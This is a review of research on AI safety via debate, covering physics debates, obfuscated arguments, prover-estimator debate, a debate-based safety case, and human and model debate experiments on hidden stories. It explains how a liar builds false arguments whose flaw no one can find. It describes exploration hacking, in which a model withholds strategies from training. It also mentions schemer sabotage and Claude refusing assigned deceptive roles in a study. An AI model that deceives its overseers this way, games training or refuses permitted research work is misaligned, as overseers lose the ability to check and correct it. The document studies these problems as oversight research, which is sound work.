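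The remedy was *cross-examination*. When a debater makes a statement, the experimenters save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which hasn't seen what followed. Here the opponent would ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy can't pick the more convenient meaning because it has no information about which half of the argument is under attack. If it consistently gives one meaning, the honest debater attacks the half that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction by asking several times.

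In theory, cross-examination also extends what a limited judge can decide. In the halving game, Alice must describe the state of a calculation at its midpoint briefly enough for the judge to read. With cross-examination, she only has to answer questions about that state, so it can be much too large to write down. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that debate can then handle every question in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and in which the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long. (In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' later version of cross-examination, Alice does write out the whole calculation.) But cross-examination may cause problems in training, because a liar must give answers that its opponent, a copy of itself, can't predict, but that are consistent with those of its own earlier copies. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

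Human debaters can't be saved and copied as a model can, so the team needed a substitute. At first, if an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters returned to the original statement, settled its meaning and replayed the debate from there. This depended on good faith, because a dishonest debater who was losing could use it to stall. The alternative was to give each debater a teammate who would read the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answer for the debater.

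### Later repairs

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) list further problems and the rules they adopted to deal with them. A dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that together suggested something false. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported when taken together. This let the honest debater attack the implication without denying a true claim.

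A liar could also keep returning to the same harmless topic until the debate ended. To prevent this, debaters now had to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. Honest debaters who knew where the flaw was would regain those points by exposing it, while a liar would keep losing points searching for a flaw in an argument that had none.

Uncertain claims needed a different way of scoring. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the liar says 99.99%. The liar's figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, so a judge who only picks winners will favour the liar 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given to the actual outcome. In base 2, the liar gains log₂(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.03 points, each time the claim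 is true and loses log₂(0.02/0.0001), or about 7.6 points, each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, the liar gains about 3 points and loses about 15.

The team also screened judges, accepting only those who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Many debates drifted into disputes about what the puzzle meant, so the team added a "question-definer", a person who knew no more physics than the judges and ruled on the wording without seeing the debate or the answer.

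### What the team learned

The published accounts contain no accuracy figures, so readers cannot tell how close the debates came to the 90% target or how much each rule helped. The evidence for cross-examination, for example, is a proof about idealised debaters and the team's impression that it "seems promising in several practical examples". The researchers did much of the testing among themselves, and Barnes played both sides of at least one debate. Michael and colleagues describe the work as small-scale, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for it.

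Qualitative findings can still be useful, because one dishonest strategy that reliably wins shows that a set of rules fails. If a person can find such a strategy, a model trained to win probably can too. Barnes thought the particular rules mattered less than learning which problems a rule change could fix, and she counted evasion and ambiguity among them. The team found no rule change that solved the problem of long false arguments whose flaw neither debater could locate, and it largely stopped there.

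### The price of expert debaters

In August 2020, the team was still recruiting debaters. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes offered $30 an hour to anyone willing to train as an honest debater, ideally for at least five hours a week over at least two months. That minimum comes to about 40 hours, or $1,200 per person, before paying judges. For the dishonest side, she wanted people who were good at physics, "very good at argumentation and deception" and convinced that a dishonest debater could win under the current rules.

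Few people fit that description. Irving and Askell had foreseen that experts would be hard to find and that many would lie badly, since most fields train people only to explain what they believe. Bad lying biases the results in debate's favour, because an honest debater's win over a clumsy liar is little evidence that honesty would beat a model that lies fluently.

Practice would help, but people practise far more slowly than a program in self-play. At an hour per debate, 10,000 games would take a person about five years of full-time work. Changing the rules or the subject can also make some of that practice useless, and the OpenAI team kept changing the rules. Someone who has judged one debate about the ice cube also can't come fresh to another. Experimenters therefore get few debates per question and can't easily separate the effect of a rule from the skill of the debaters. Michael and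 colleagues later ran a larger study with human debaters, which took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. They suggest that putting enough pressure on debaters to uncover the best dishonest strategies may be practical only with AI debaters.

The OpenAI team briefly tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because it forces debaters to explain concepts the judge finds unfamiliar. Anyone who reads a hidden text becomes an expert on it, though, so these experts are cheaper than physicists. Repeatable tests of debate are hard to design, and as Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, reading comprehension on long texts became a common substitute.

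## Since 2020: false arguments that honest debaters cannot refute

OpenAI's physics debates stalled on long false arguments in which neither debater could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments*. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, usually because they have reached the right answer some other way, but doesn't know which step to attack. The judge examines only the disputed step, so a debater who can't pick the flawed step loses.

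### An error that neither side can find

In the simplest example, a short calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing what divides it. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation never involves its factors, 3 and 5. Refined versions of this test work on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers is much harder. When the number is the product of two large random primes, no known method for ordinary computers is fast enough to be practical, and RSA encryption relies on this.

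Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of this kind, is prime. If it had factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root. She splits the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob has run the primality test and knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he picks the wrong one, he spends the rest of the debate disputing a true claim and loses. If he picks the right one, Alice splits that range again, so to win he would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row. Anyone who could do that reliably could factor the number. In the prime-counting game of 2018, Bob never had to guess, because the numbers were small enough for him to check both halves.

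Bob can still say that there must be an error somewhere, but this doesn't persuade the judge, because Alice can say the same about his proof that the test is reliable, which also has many steps. Either way, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other rejects without naming a flaw. Spot checks hardly help, because if one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 at random finds it only 2% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as in an honest argument.

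Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that when an honest debater claims an argument has a flaw but can't locate it, the liar usually replies that an opponent who really knew of a flaw could point it out. A judge who accepts this reply will believe obfuscated arguments, but one who rejects it will let liars defeat any long true argument just by insisting that it contains an error. Checking every step would avoid this problem, but a judge with time to do that would not need a debate.

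Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example itself would defeat debate. Bob could probably convince the judge that factors are hard to find, whereas an error in the proof of the test would be easy to find, so Alice's failure to point out an error counts against her. The honest and dishonest arguments in the physics debates did not differ so obviously.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

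The general method is easiest to see in formal logic, where "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She chooses a statement A that she thinks has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A then F", and if A is false, it is A itself.

She then defends each of them in the same way. To support A, she picks another statement, B, that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts "if B then A" and "if (if B then A), then A". Once she does the same for "if A then F", she has made four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with one error. Alice can do this without knowing where the error is, as long as neither she nor Bob can do better than guess whether the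 statements she picks are true.

In a physics debate, a dishonest debater would look for a relevant-sounding subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors, and they reported no win rates, so it is unclear how often the strategy would succeed.

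Honest arguments can look just as unwieldy. The team wrote out parts of two, and each already had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. At the points where the argument ended, the largest disagreement was over whether a claim was almost certain or only 96% likely. Even doubts this small add up, because if a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims that are each 96% likely, it has only a 29% chance of holding. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is probably unrealistic.

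### Why experts brought the problem to light

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might require more computation than the debaters have. The 2018 proof avoided this difficulty by assuming unlimited computing power. The physics debates also showed that a liar can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language.

This probably came up only because the debaters were experts. A physicist may be justified in being 90% confident in an answer because they have solved many similar problems and one approach feels cleaner than another, yet they may be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. When a liar splits the problem in an unfamiliar way, the physicist's intuition about the whole answer doesn't extend to the pieces. An AI system that has learned from many examples could be in the same position.

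Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate's result is trustworthy only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless many steps fail. With realistic debaters, the problems debate can solve shrink from the complexity class PSPACE to a smaller class, MA. In MA, every "yes" answer has a proof that a polynomial-time checker can verify using random numbers. Later theoretical work has tried both kinds of argument.

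### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate* in 2023. It is "doubly" efficient because both the judge and the honest debater need only a feasible amount of computation. Debaters must write out the full argument in steps that a person can judge, instead of splitting a claim a little at a time. An honest opponent can then always beat a false argument. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 would fail under this rule because she would have to write out more steps than anyone could produce.

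Doubly-efficient debate makes more work for honest debaters too. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe an AI that submits a large change to a program. In a step-by-step debate, it has to explain only the line that its opponent disputes. In doubly-efficient debate, it has to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The method therefore suits questions with arguments short enough to write down, and using it means giving up much of the original hope that debaters could settle an enormous argument by exploring a small part of it.

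### Estimating where the error might be

The 2025 paper introduced *prover–estimator debate*, which keeps the step-by-step form and relies on robust arguments. Alice, the prover, states an answer and splits her case into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the end, the judge decides one small claim. If nobody can find the flaw in Alice's argument, she now loses, because she has to point out a mistake in Bob's probabilities.

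Alice can earn points in three ways, and Bob loses whatever she gains:

- at the start, if Bob's probability for the main claim agrees with her answer;
- after each split, if she has correctly said in which direction Bob's earlier estimate for a claim differs from what his new estimates for its parts imply;
- at the end, if she has correctly said in which direction Bob's last estimate differs from the judge's verdict.

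Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims that all have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can counter the argument without finding the error. He gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%, and adds that exactly one of the ten is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice can't gain points by exposing a contradiction. She can instead pick a subclaim and say that 90% is too low, and the judge then checks it. She gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" would also average zero.

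An honest Alice must be able to do better, and whether she can depends on her argument. Bob can lie too, by denying a true claim. If her conclusion needs all ten subclaims, he again only has to say that one of them is probably false, so he can give each a 90% chance of being true and be wrong by just 10 points on each. If any six of the ten are enough, he has to make five of them fail, so he must give each a 50% chance, and Alice can expose a much larger error.

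Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ. A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. The argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10, and the one that needs any six has a ρ of 2. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Overturning this claim requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

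The rules fix ρ in advance and multiply the points at stake by it each round. The table shows what Alice earns on average if ρ is 2 and there is a single split, which puts 0.25 points at stake at the start, 0.5 on consistency and 1 on the judge's verdict.

| Alice's claim | Bob's play | Bob's probability for the main claim | Bob's probability for each subclaim | Alice's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
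| True, any six of ten subclaims suffice | Honest | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |
| True, any six of ten subclaims suffice | Denies it | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| True, needs all ten subclaims | Denies it | 0% | 90% | 0.1 |
| False, one hidden error in ten subclaims | Honest | 0% | 90% | 0 |

Against the stable argument, Bob loses 0.5 points by lying, instead of 0.25. He would also lose 0.5 if he contradicted himself by denying the main claim and then admitting that the subclaims are true. Against the argument that needs all ten subclaims, he loses only 0.1 by lying, so he will lie. His estimates then match his honest estimates for the false argument with a hidden error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol cannot tell such arguments apart, and it rejects both. Without stability, the protocol is safe in this sense but not useful. It does not solve the problem Barnes and Christiano posed,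 which was to tell a long, fragile argument that is true from one that is false.

### What the proof guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice earns at least a fixed amount on average if her argument is stable and she can answer all of its subclaims correctly. They also proved that, whatever strategy Alice uses, a Bob with not too much more computation than she has can limit her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of her answers that are correct. So if Alice commits to a strategy first, choosing it to maximize her reward against Bob's best response, she will answer nearly all questions correctly.

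Stability also makes training more practical. If each claim has ten subclaims and an opponent can only guess which to attack, exposing one hidden error after four levels of splitting takes roughly 10,000 debates. With a ρ of 2, it takes about 16.

The guarantee has limits beyond stability. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims this exceeds a billion, so in practice the splits have to be small. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. It constructs him by starting with uniform guesses and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, which requires knowing the truth, so training would have to find him some other way.

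In July 2026, a revised version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability. The revision leaves open how many important questions have stable arguments. Conclusions that rest on many noisy pieces of evidence, as in much of science, are good candidates, but mathematical proofs are not, because one false step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and use debate for the rest.

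### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. They used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY and gave both roles to copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion parameters. The prover argued for an answer, and the estimator, which could see the passage, assigned the probabilities. Larger commercial models judged the final claims by majority vote.

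The estimator learned directly from labels for the subclaims. Its penalty was the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability it gave and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Giving a false claim a probability of 0.9 led to a penalty of 0.81. Training updated the estimator in each of up to 100 rounds and the prover in every fifth round, so the prover changed at most 20 times.

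Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward remained mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Runs with three- and eight-billion-parameter models looked similar, and the run with the larger model took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate by the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time.

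Guan and Hou conclude that the models fell into "degenerate strategies", either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. They call the failure structural and not just a matter of scale. Their measurements support a weaker conclusion. The prover hardly changed, so it cannot have learned to exploit the estimator, and a model that can't split a question about a story into relevant parts can't really play the game. The debates were also shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou describe two comparison methods, direct answering and conventional debate, but report no results for either. They list small models and limited computing power among the study's limitations.

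The result is still a useful warning that training may not produce a good estimator even when one is proven to exist. Even direct labels for the subclaims, which developers would not have on questions they can't check, were not enough here. Larger models may not be ready either. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models become less accurate after a few turns of arguing back and forth, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours.

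### What a case for honesty would still need

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. Irving was one of the authors, and they had prover–estimator debate in mind. The system is an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, before its developers reset the data centre. Honesty here simply means giving correct answers. The developers would have to establish four claims:

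1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in no more than a small share of cases.
3. This share does not grow once the system is in use, because developers keep training it with debates about its actual work.
4. A system that is wrong this often cannot cause unacceptable harm.

*Exploration hacking* is a major obstacle to establishing that training has reached an equilibrium. It occurs when a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might withhold good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. UK AISI does not know how to rule this out. One idea is to stop training one debater, Alice, and train the other, Bob, further against her. If her reward does not fall much, she was probably not holding back.

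The limit on errors depends on a hypothetical process, far too large to run, in which a judge evaluates every possible argument and counterargument. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers with a fraction of the work. This requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and prover–estimator debate also requires the arguments to be stable. UK AISI had no evidence for stability and left that box in its diagram empty.

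The imaginary process also has to produce the truth. Some truths may be knowable only from experience with many examples, with no chain of argument to support them. A liar might also shift the meaning of a term between subclaims, as with "the iceberg" in the physics debates. Prover–estimator debate has no cross-examination to catch this. Finally, the human judgements at the end of each line of argument must not be systematically wrong.

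Even if all this worked, the argument would cover only uses in which a few mistakes do little damage. An agent with a 1% error rate takes about five bad actions in 500. That is tolerable if sabotaging a research project requires 50 bad actions, but not if it requires one. UK AISI treats every error as if a competent schemer had chosen it to do the most harm, and concedes that the overall argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

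Researchers disagree about whether anyone can close such gaps. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, at the ILIAD III conference. Each began by stating beliefs he expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superintelligent systems to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

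Irving disagrees, but he said in the interview with 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments and that no current method of scalable oversight definitely works at scale. He also thought that the right time to slow down AI development had already passed. His new organisation, Resolution, hopes to use mathematical models and small experiments to find out which training methods fail against obstacles like obfuscated arguments, and then to help AI developers test the remaining methods on larger models.

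## 2021–2023: human debaters with a text the judge cannot see

The experts in experiments at New York University (NYU) were people who had just read a short story. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) describes this as using reading time in place of expertise. When a judge has learned too much about one story, the researchers can switch to another.

### A test that defeats skimming

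The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test also used in Anthropic's sandwiching experiment. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to create it, most of whom had a degree or work experience in literature or teaching. The writers read texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly old science-fiction stories, and wrote ten questions about each, with four possible answers per question.

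Two groups of people then tried the questions. One group could read the text for as long as they liked, and also said which wrong answer was most tempting. The other had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, then five more seconds to choose. Pang and colleagues labelled a question "hard" if most of the hurried group got it wrong, and about half of the 6,737 questions qualified. New readers without a time limit got 89.1% of the hard questions right by majority vote. Choosing the answer that shares the most words with the text gives the right answer only 26.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

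For debates, the NYU researchers kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and assigned one person to argue for each. The debaters could highlight passages of the story, and the software showed those passages to the judge word for word. The judge therefore knew that a quotation was genuine, but not whether the next sentence in the story changed its meaning.

### One argument for each answer

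Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, began with the simplest version of debate, in which each side makes one argument and nobody replies. They hired 14 experienced writers to write the arguments because language models still handled long texts badly. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended, and 50 cents for a wrong one, which is harder to defend.

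The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They could see the story, but for only 90 seconds. They saw it alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments. On the roughly half of the questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers, the quotations raised the judges' accuracy slightly, from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

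Lack of time probably wasn't the reason. Judges who saw the arguments typically answered after 57 seconds, and in pilot tests, having 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading, but these judges were no more or less accurate than the others. When judges could see the arguments, each additional quotation for an answer made them about four percentage points more likely to choose it.

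Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently. If one argument was misleading, the writer of the other didn't point this out.

When Bowman announced the result online, Barnes replied that OpenAI's own debates about stories had a different problem. Readers often sense from a story's style or word choice that it implies something, but can't say which words gave them that impression, so they have nothing to show a judge. She guessed that the NYU debates had been too short. Christiano strongly suspected that longer debates could settle these questions, and wrote that it would be "a pretty significant update" about debate or human reasoning if they couldn't.

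### Adding a rebuttal

The same group next tested rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). New writers rebutted the existing arguments and could add their own quotations. The researchers tested 32 freelance judges, kept the better-performing half, and gave them five minutes with the story and other material for each judgment. Judges could abstain, and the bonuses made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure at first, and less than 75% sure later. The table shows the judges' final answers as percentages.

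| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60%: story and quotations | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Abstain below 60%: arguments and rebuttals added | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Abstain below 75%: story and quotations | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Abstain below 75%: arguments and rebuttals added | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

The arguments again made no significant difference. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to their target, so poor writing doesn't seem to have been the cause. They partly attributed the result to the questions. In some, the facts of the story plainly ruled out one answer. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of the story, and a writer could make a fair case for either answer.

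Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate did not help with reading comprehension. But their judges could already answer most of the questions from the story and the quotations, so the debaters had little to add.

### Taking the story away

In the next study, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the NYU debate team with at least a year of competitive debating experience. They made up about half the team, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The others were six of the researchers and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The researchers used only hard questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and that took more than a sentence or two of the story to answer.

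The judge began each debate by giving a probability for each answer, usually close to 50%. The debaters then wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. After that they took turns, writing at most 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation. Between rounds, the judge updated the probabilities in view of the debaters and could ask questions or demand evidence. The software held back the debaters' latest statements until both were ready, because liars often took longer to write.

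The judge decided when to stop, and received a score of

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. As in OpenAI's later scoring rule, the logarithm makes exaggerated confidence costly. The penalty for continuing is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure should continue if another round is likely to raise this to 92%. Debaters scored the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. Everyone earned an hourly wage whatever their score, but the researchers ranked them on leaderboards.

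In the consultancies, one adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge could get as much text per round as in a debate.

### One question, argued with and without an opponent

One of the stories, "The Cool War", is about a Russian spy called Pashkov who sells weapons to two Cubans. The question is whether he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own scheme. The second answer is correct.

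In the debate, the dishonest side quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest side quoted a passage about the Cubans' arrest. The judge was 70% sure of the wrong answer but asked both sides for more, and later asked the honest debater how Pashkov could have framed the Cubans. The honest debater quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The dishonest debater had no answer, and the judge ended the debate 99% sure of the correct answer.

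In the consultancy, an adviser defended the wrong answer with the same remark about the United States. The judge asked what evidence an opponent would use, and the adviser mentioned the arrest but not that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, but neither passage helped. After 11 turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that the adviser was hiding something.

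Michael and colleagues picked this example because it illustrates the difference so clearly, and most cases were less tidy.

### Results

The study had 413 sessions. In some of them, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, replaced the human debaters or adviser, but the judges were always human.

| | Sessions | Judge's accuracy (%) | Rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Calibration error (points) | Judge's average score |
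|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, people | 154 | 84 | 2.7 | 362 | 11 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy, people | 96 | 74 | 4.0 | 402 | 17 | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78 | 3.8 | 127 | 16 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 | 76 | 80 | 4.2 | 169 | 17 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies. Judges probably couldn't have done much better than about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8%. Advisers in consultancies quoted more in each round than debaters did, perhaps because a judge had little other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim also gains credibility when an opponent who has read the story doesn't contest it.

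A judge who answered 50% at the start and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged better than that only in human debates. In the other sessions, they were right far more often than chance but lost points through long sessions and confident mistakes. Judges were overconfident after human debates too. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is fairly weak. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time, or nearly 5% after adjusting for differences between judges. The comparison also wasn't fully controlled. The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June. By then the participants had practiced debate for months but were still learning how to question a lone adviser, which may account for some of the gap.

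### Where the judges went wrong

The researchers read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each, and noted one or more causes.

In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had not extracted the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Dishonest advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time overall. Michael and colleagues expect this to get worse with longer texts and more skilful advisers.

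In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater left out an important piece of evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument. Judges stopped after a single round in 25%, and immediately after changing their mind in another 8%, so the debaters could not respond to the reasoning behind the verdict. In one debate, the judge assigned 70% probability to the wrong answer after the opening statements and stopped there because they thought a follow-up was unlikely.

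Michael and colleagues find this encouraging, since better debaters would miss less evidence and a rule could require judges to wait another round. But dishonest debaters would improve too. The analysis also can't show how often a dishonest debater lost by overlooking a better lie, because someone would have to invent the lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Bowman, who worked on the study, was less confident that improvements would be easy. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he said that after months of practice, judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions.

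### Why the result changed

Unlike in the earlier studies, judges in 2023 couldn't read the story, so the debaters were their only source of information. In 2022, judges could skim the story and ignore the arguments, and some did.

The debates could also go on for as long as the judge wanted, so any claim could be challenged in another round. Writers in 2022 knew there would be at most one rebuttal, and could rely on claims that a second would have refuted. Judges could also ask for the information they needed, and in the debate about Pashkov a question brought out the decisive quotation. In an earlier pilot without questions, judges stayed confused about basic points, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how clear their case was.

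The judges also had more practice. They worked on the debates for months, learned the right answer after each one, and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Crowd workers answering in under a minute had much less reason to weigh an argument carefully.

The studies also measured different things, which is part of the explanation, so both results can be true. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the relevant quotations. Michael and colleagues asked whether a judge who has neither does better with two opposing experts than with one who may be lying. Their comparison, an adviser assigned to lie half the time, is also easier to beat than most real alternatives, and later studies took up this criticism.

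Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The 2022 results are evidence against the idea that two opposing arguments are enough to help a hurried reader.

### GPT-4 as the debater

Michael and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could process a whole story at once. They gave it an explanation of the rules and two sample transcripts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so having an opponent made no measurable difference.

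GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for people. It also rarely engaged with its opponent's points, and judges rated its debates 1.6 out of 5 for engagement, compared with 2.5 for human debates. When two copies of GPT-4 argued about Pashkov, both kept returning to his remark about the United States. The judge called the debate "circular" and ended it only 65% sure of the correct answer.

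GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers, which made consultancy look better than it would with an adviser more skilled at deception. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the correct one. OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful and honest, and it often revealed its deception if the judge asked for a summary of the story or for the case against its own answer. Judges found it harder to assess when it was honest, because failing to catch it in a lie didn't prove it was telling the truth.

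An opponent can't add much if the adviser already exposes its own lies, or if the opponent doesn't find the evidence that would refute them. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about GPT-4 than about debate, and more careful instructions might have improved GPT-4's performance. Michael and colleagues also suggest that as debaters become more skilled, judges become more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Moving from GPT-4 to skilled people raised accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%, but neither change was statistically significant, and two kinds of debater are too few to establish a trend.

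### What a hidden story leaves out

The debaters in these experiments knew more than the judge but didn't reason better. Once a judge had the line about the planted invoice, they could understand it as well as the debaters could. Using a short story also limits how well the experiments test a gap in knowledge. Bowman points out in his talk that the debaters reveal more of the text each round, so in a long enough debate the judge could read the story and ignore the arguments. Elasky and Nakasako write that in experiments with language models, debate's advantage disappears when the judge can see all the material.

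The NYU group tried to create a wider gap by asking people who couldn't program to judge debates about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. The judges saw a short program and an input, and had to choose between two possible outputs. They were right in eight debates and all ten consultancies when GPT-4 Turbo was arguing, and in eight debates and nine consultancies when Claude 3 Opus was arguing about harder programs.

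The group didn't count this against debate, because an opponent has little to correct when a lone adviser almost never fools anyone. GPT-4 Turbo defended wrong outputs with vague remarks about the program's "abstract" logic. Claude refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy programs it sometimes switched to the correct side. On harder programs it was more willing to defend wrong answers, but it also made more mistakes when defending correct ones. The group dropped the project in that form because it needed models that could argue well for a false answer.

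## Since 2023: language models take over as debaters

GPT-4 debated poorly at NYU, either because language models could not yet debate or because nobody had worked out how to make them. Two other projects from the same period, which also hid stories from the judge, had more success. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described early experiments at Anthropic with its model Claude 2. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger study, with models as debaters and both models and people as judges. Michael told Quanta Magazine that the models in that study were "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

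### Running a model as a debater

A model debater is an ordinary chat model with a long set of instructions. In Khan and colleagues' study, a debate went as follows:

1. Two copies of a model each receive the story, the question, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The researchers assign one answer to each copy.
2. Each copy first writes private notes, which neither the opponent nor the judge sees. In the first round it plans its case and picks quotations. In the second it lists the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, and in the third it prepares replies to the opponent's criticisms.
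3. It then writes its public argument, aiming for 100 words. A program rejects drafts under 70 or over 150 words.
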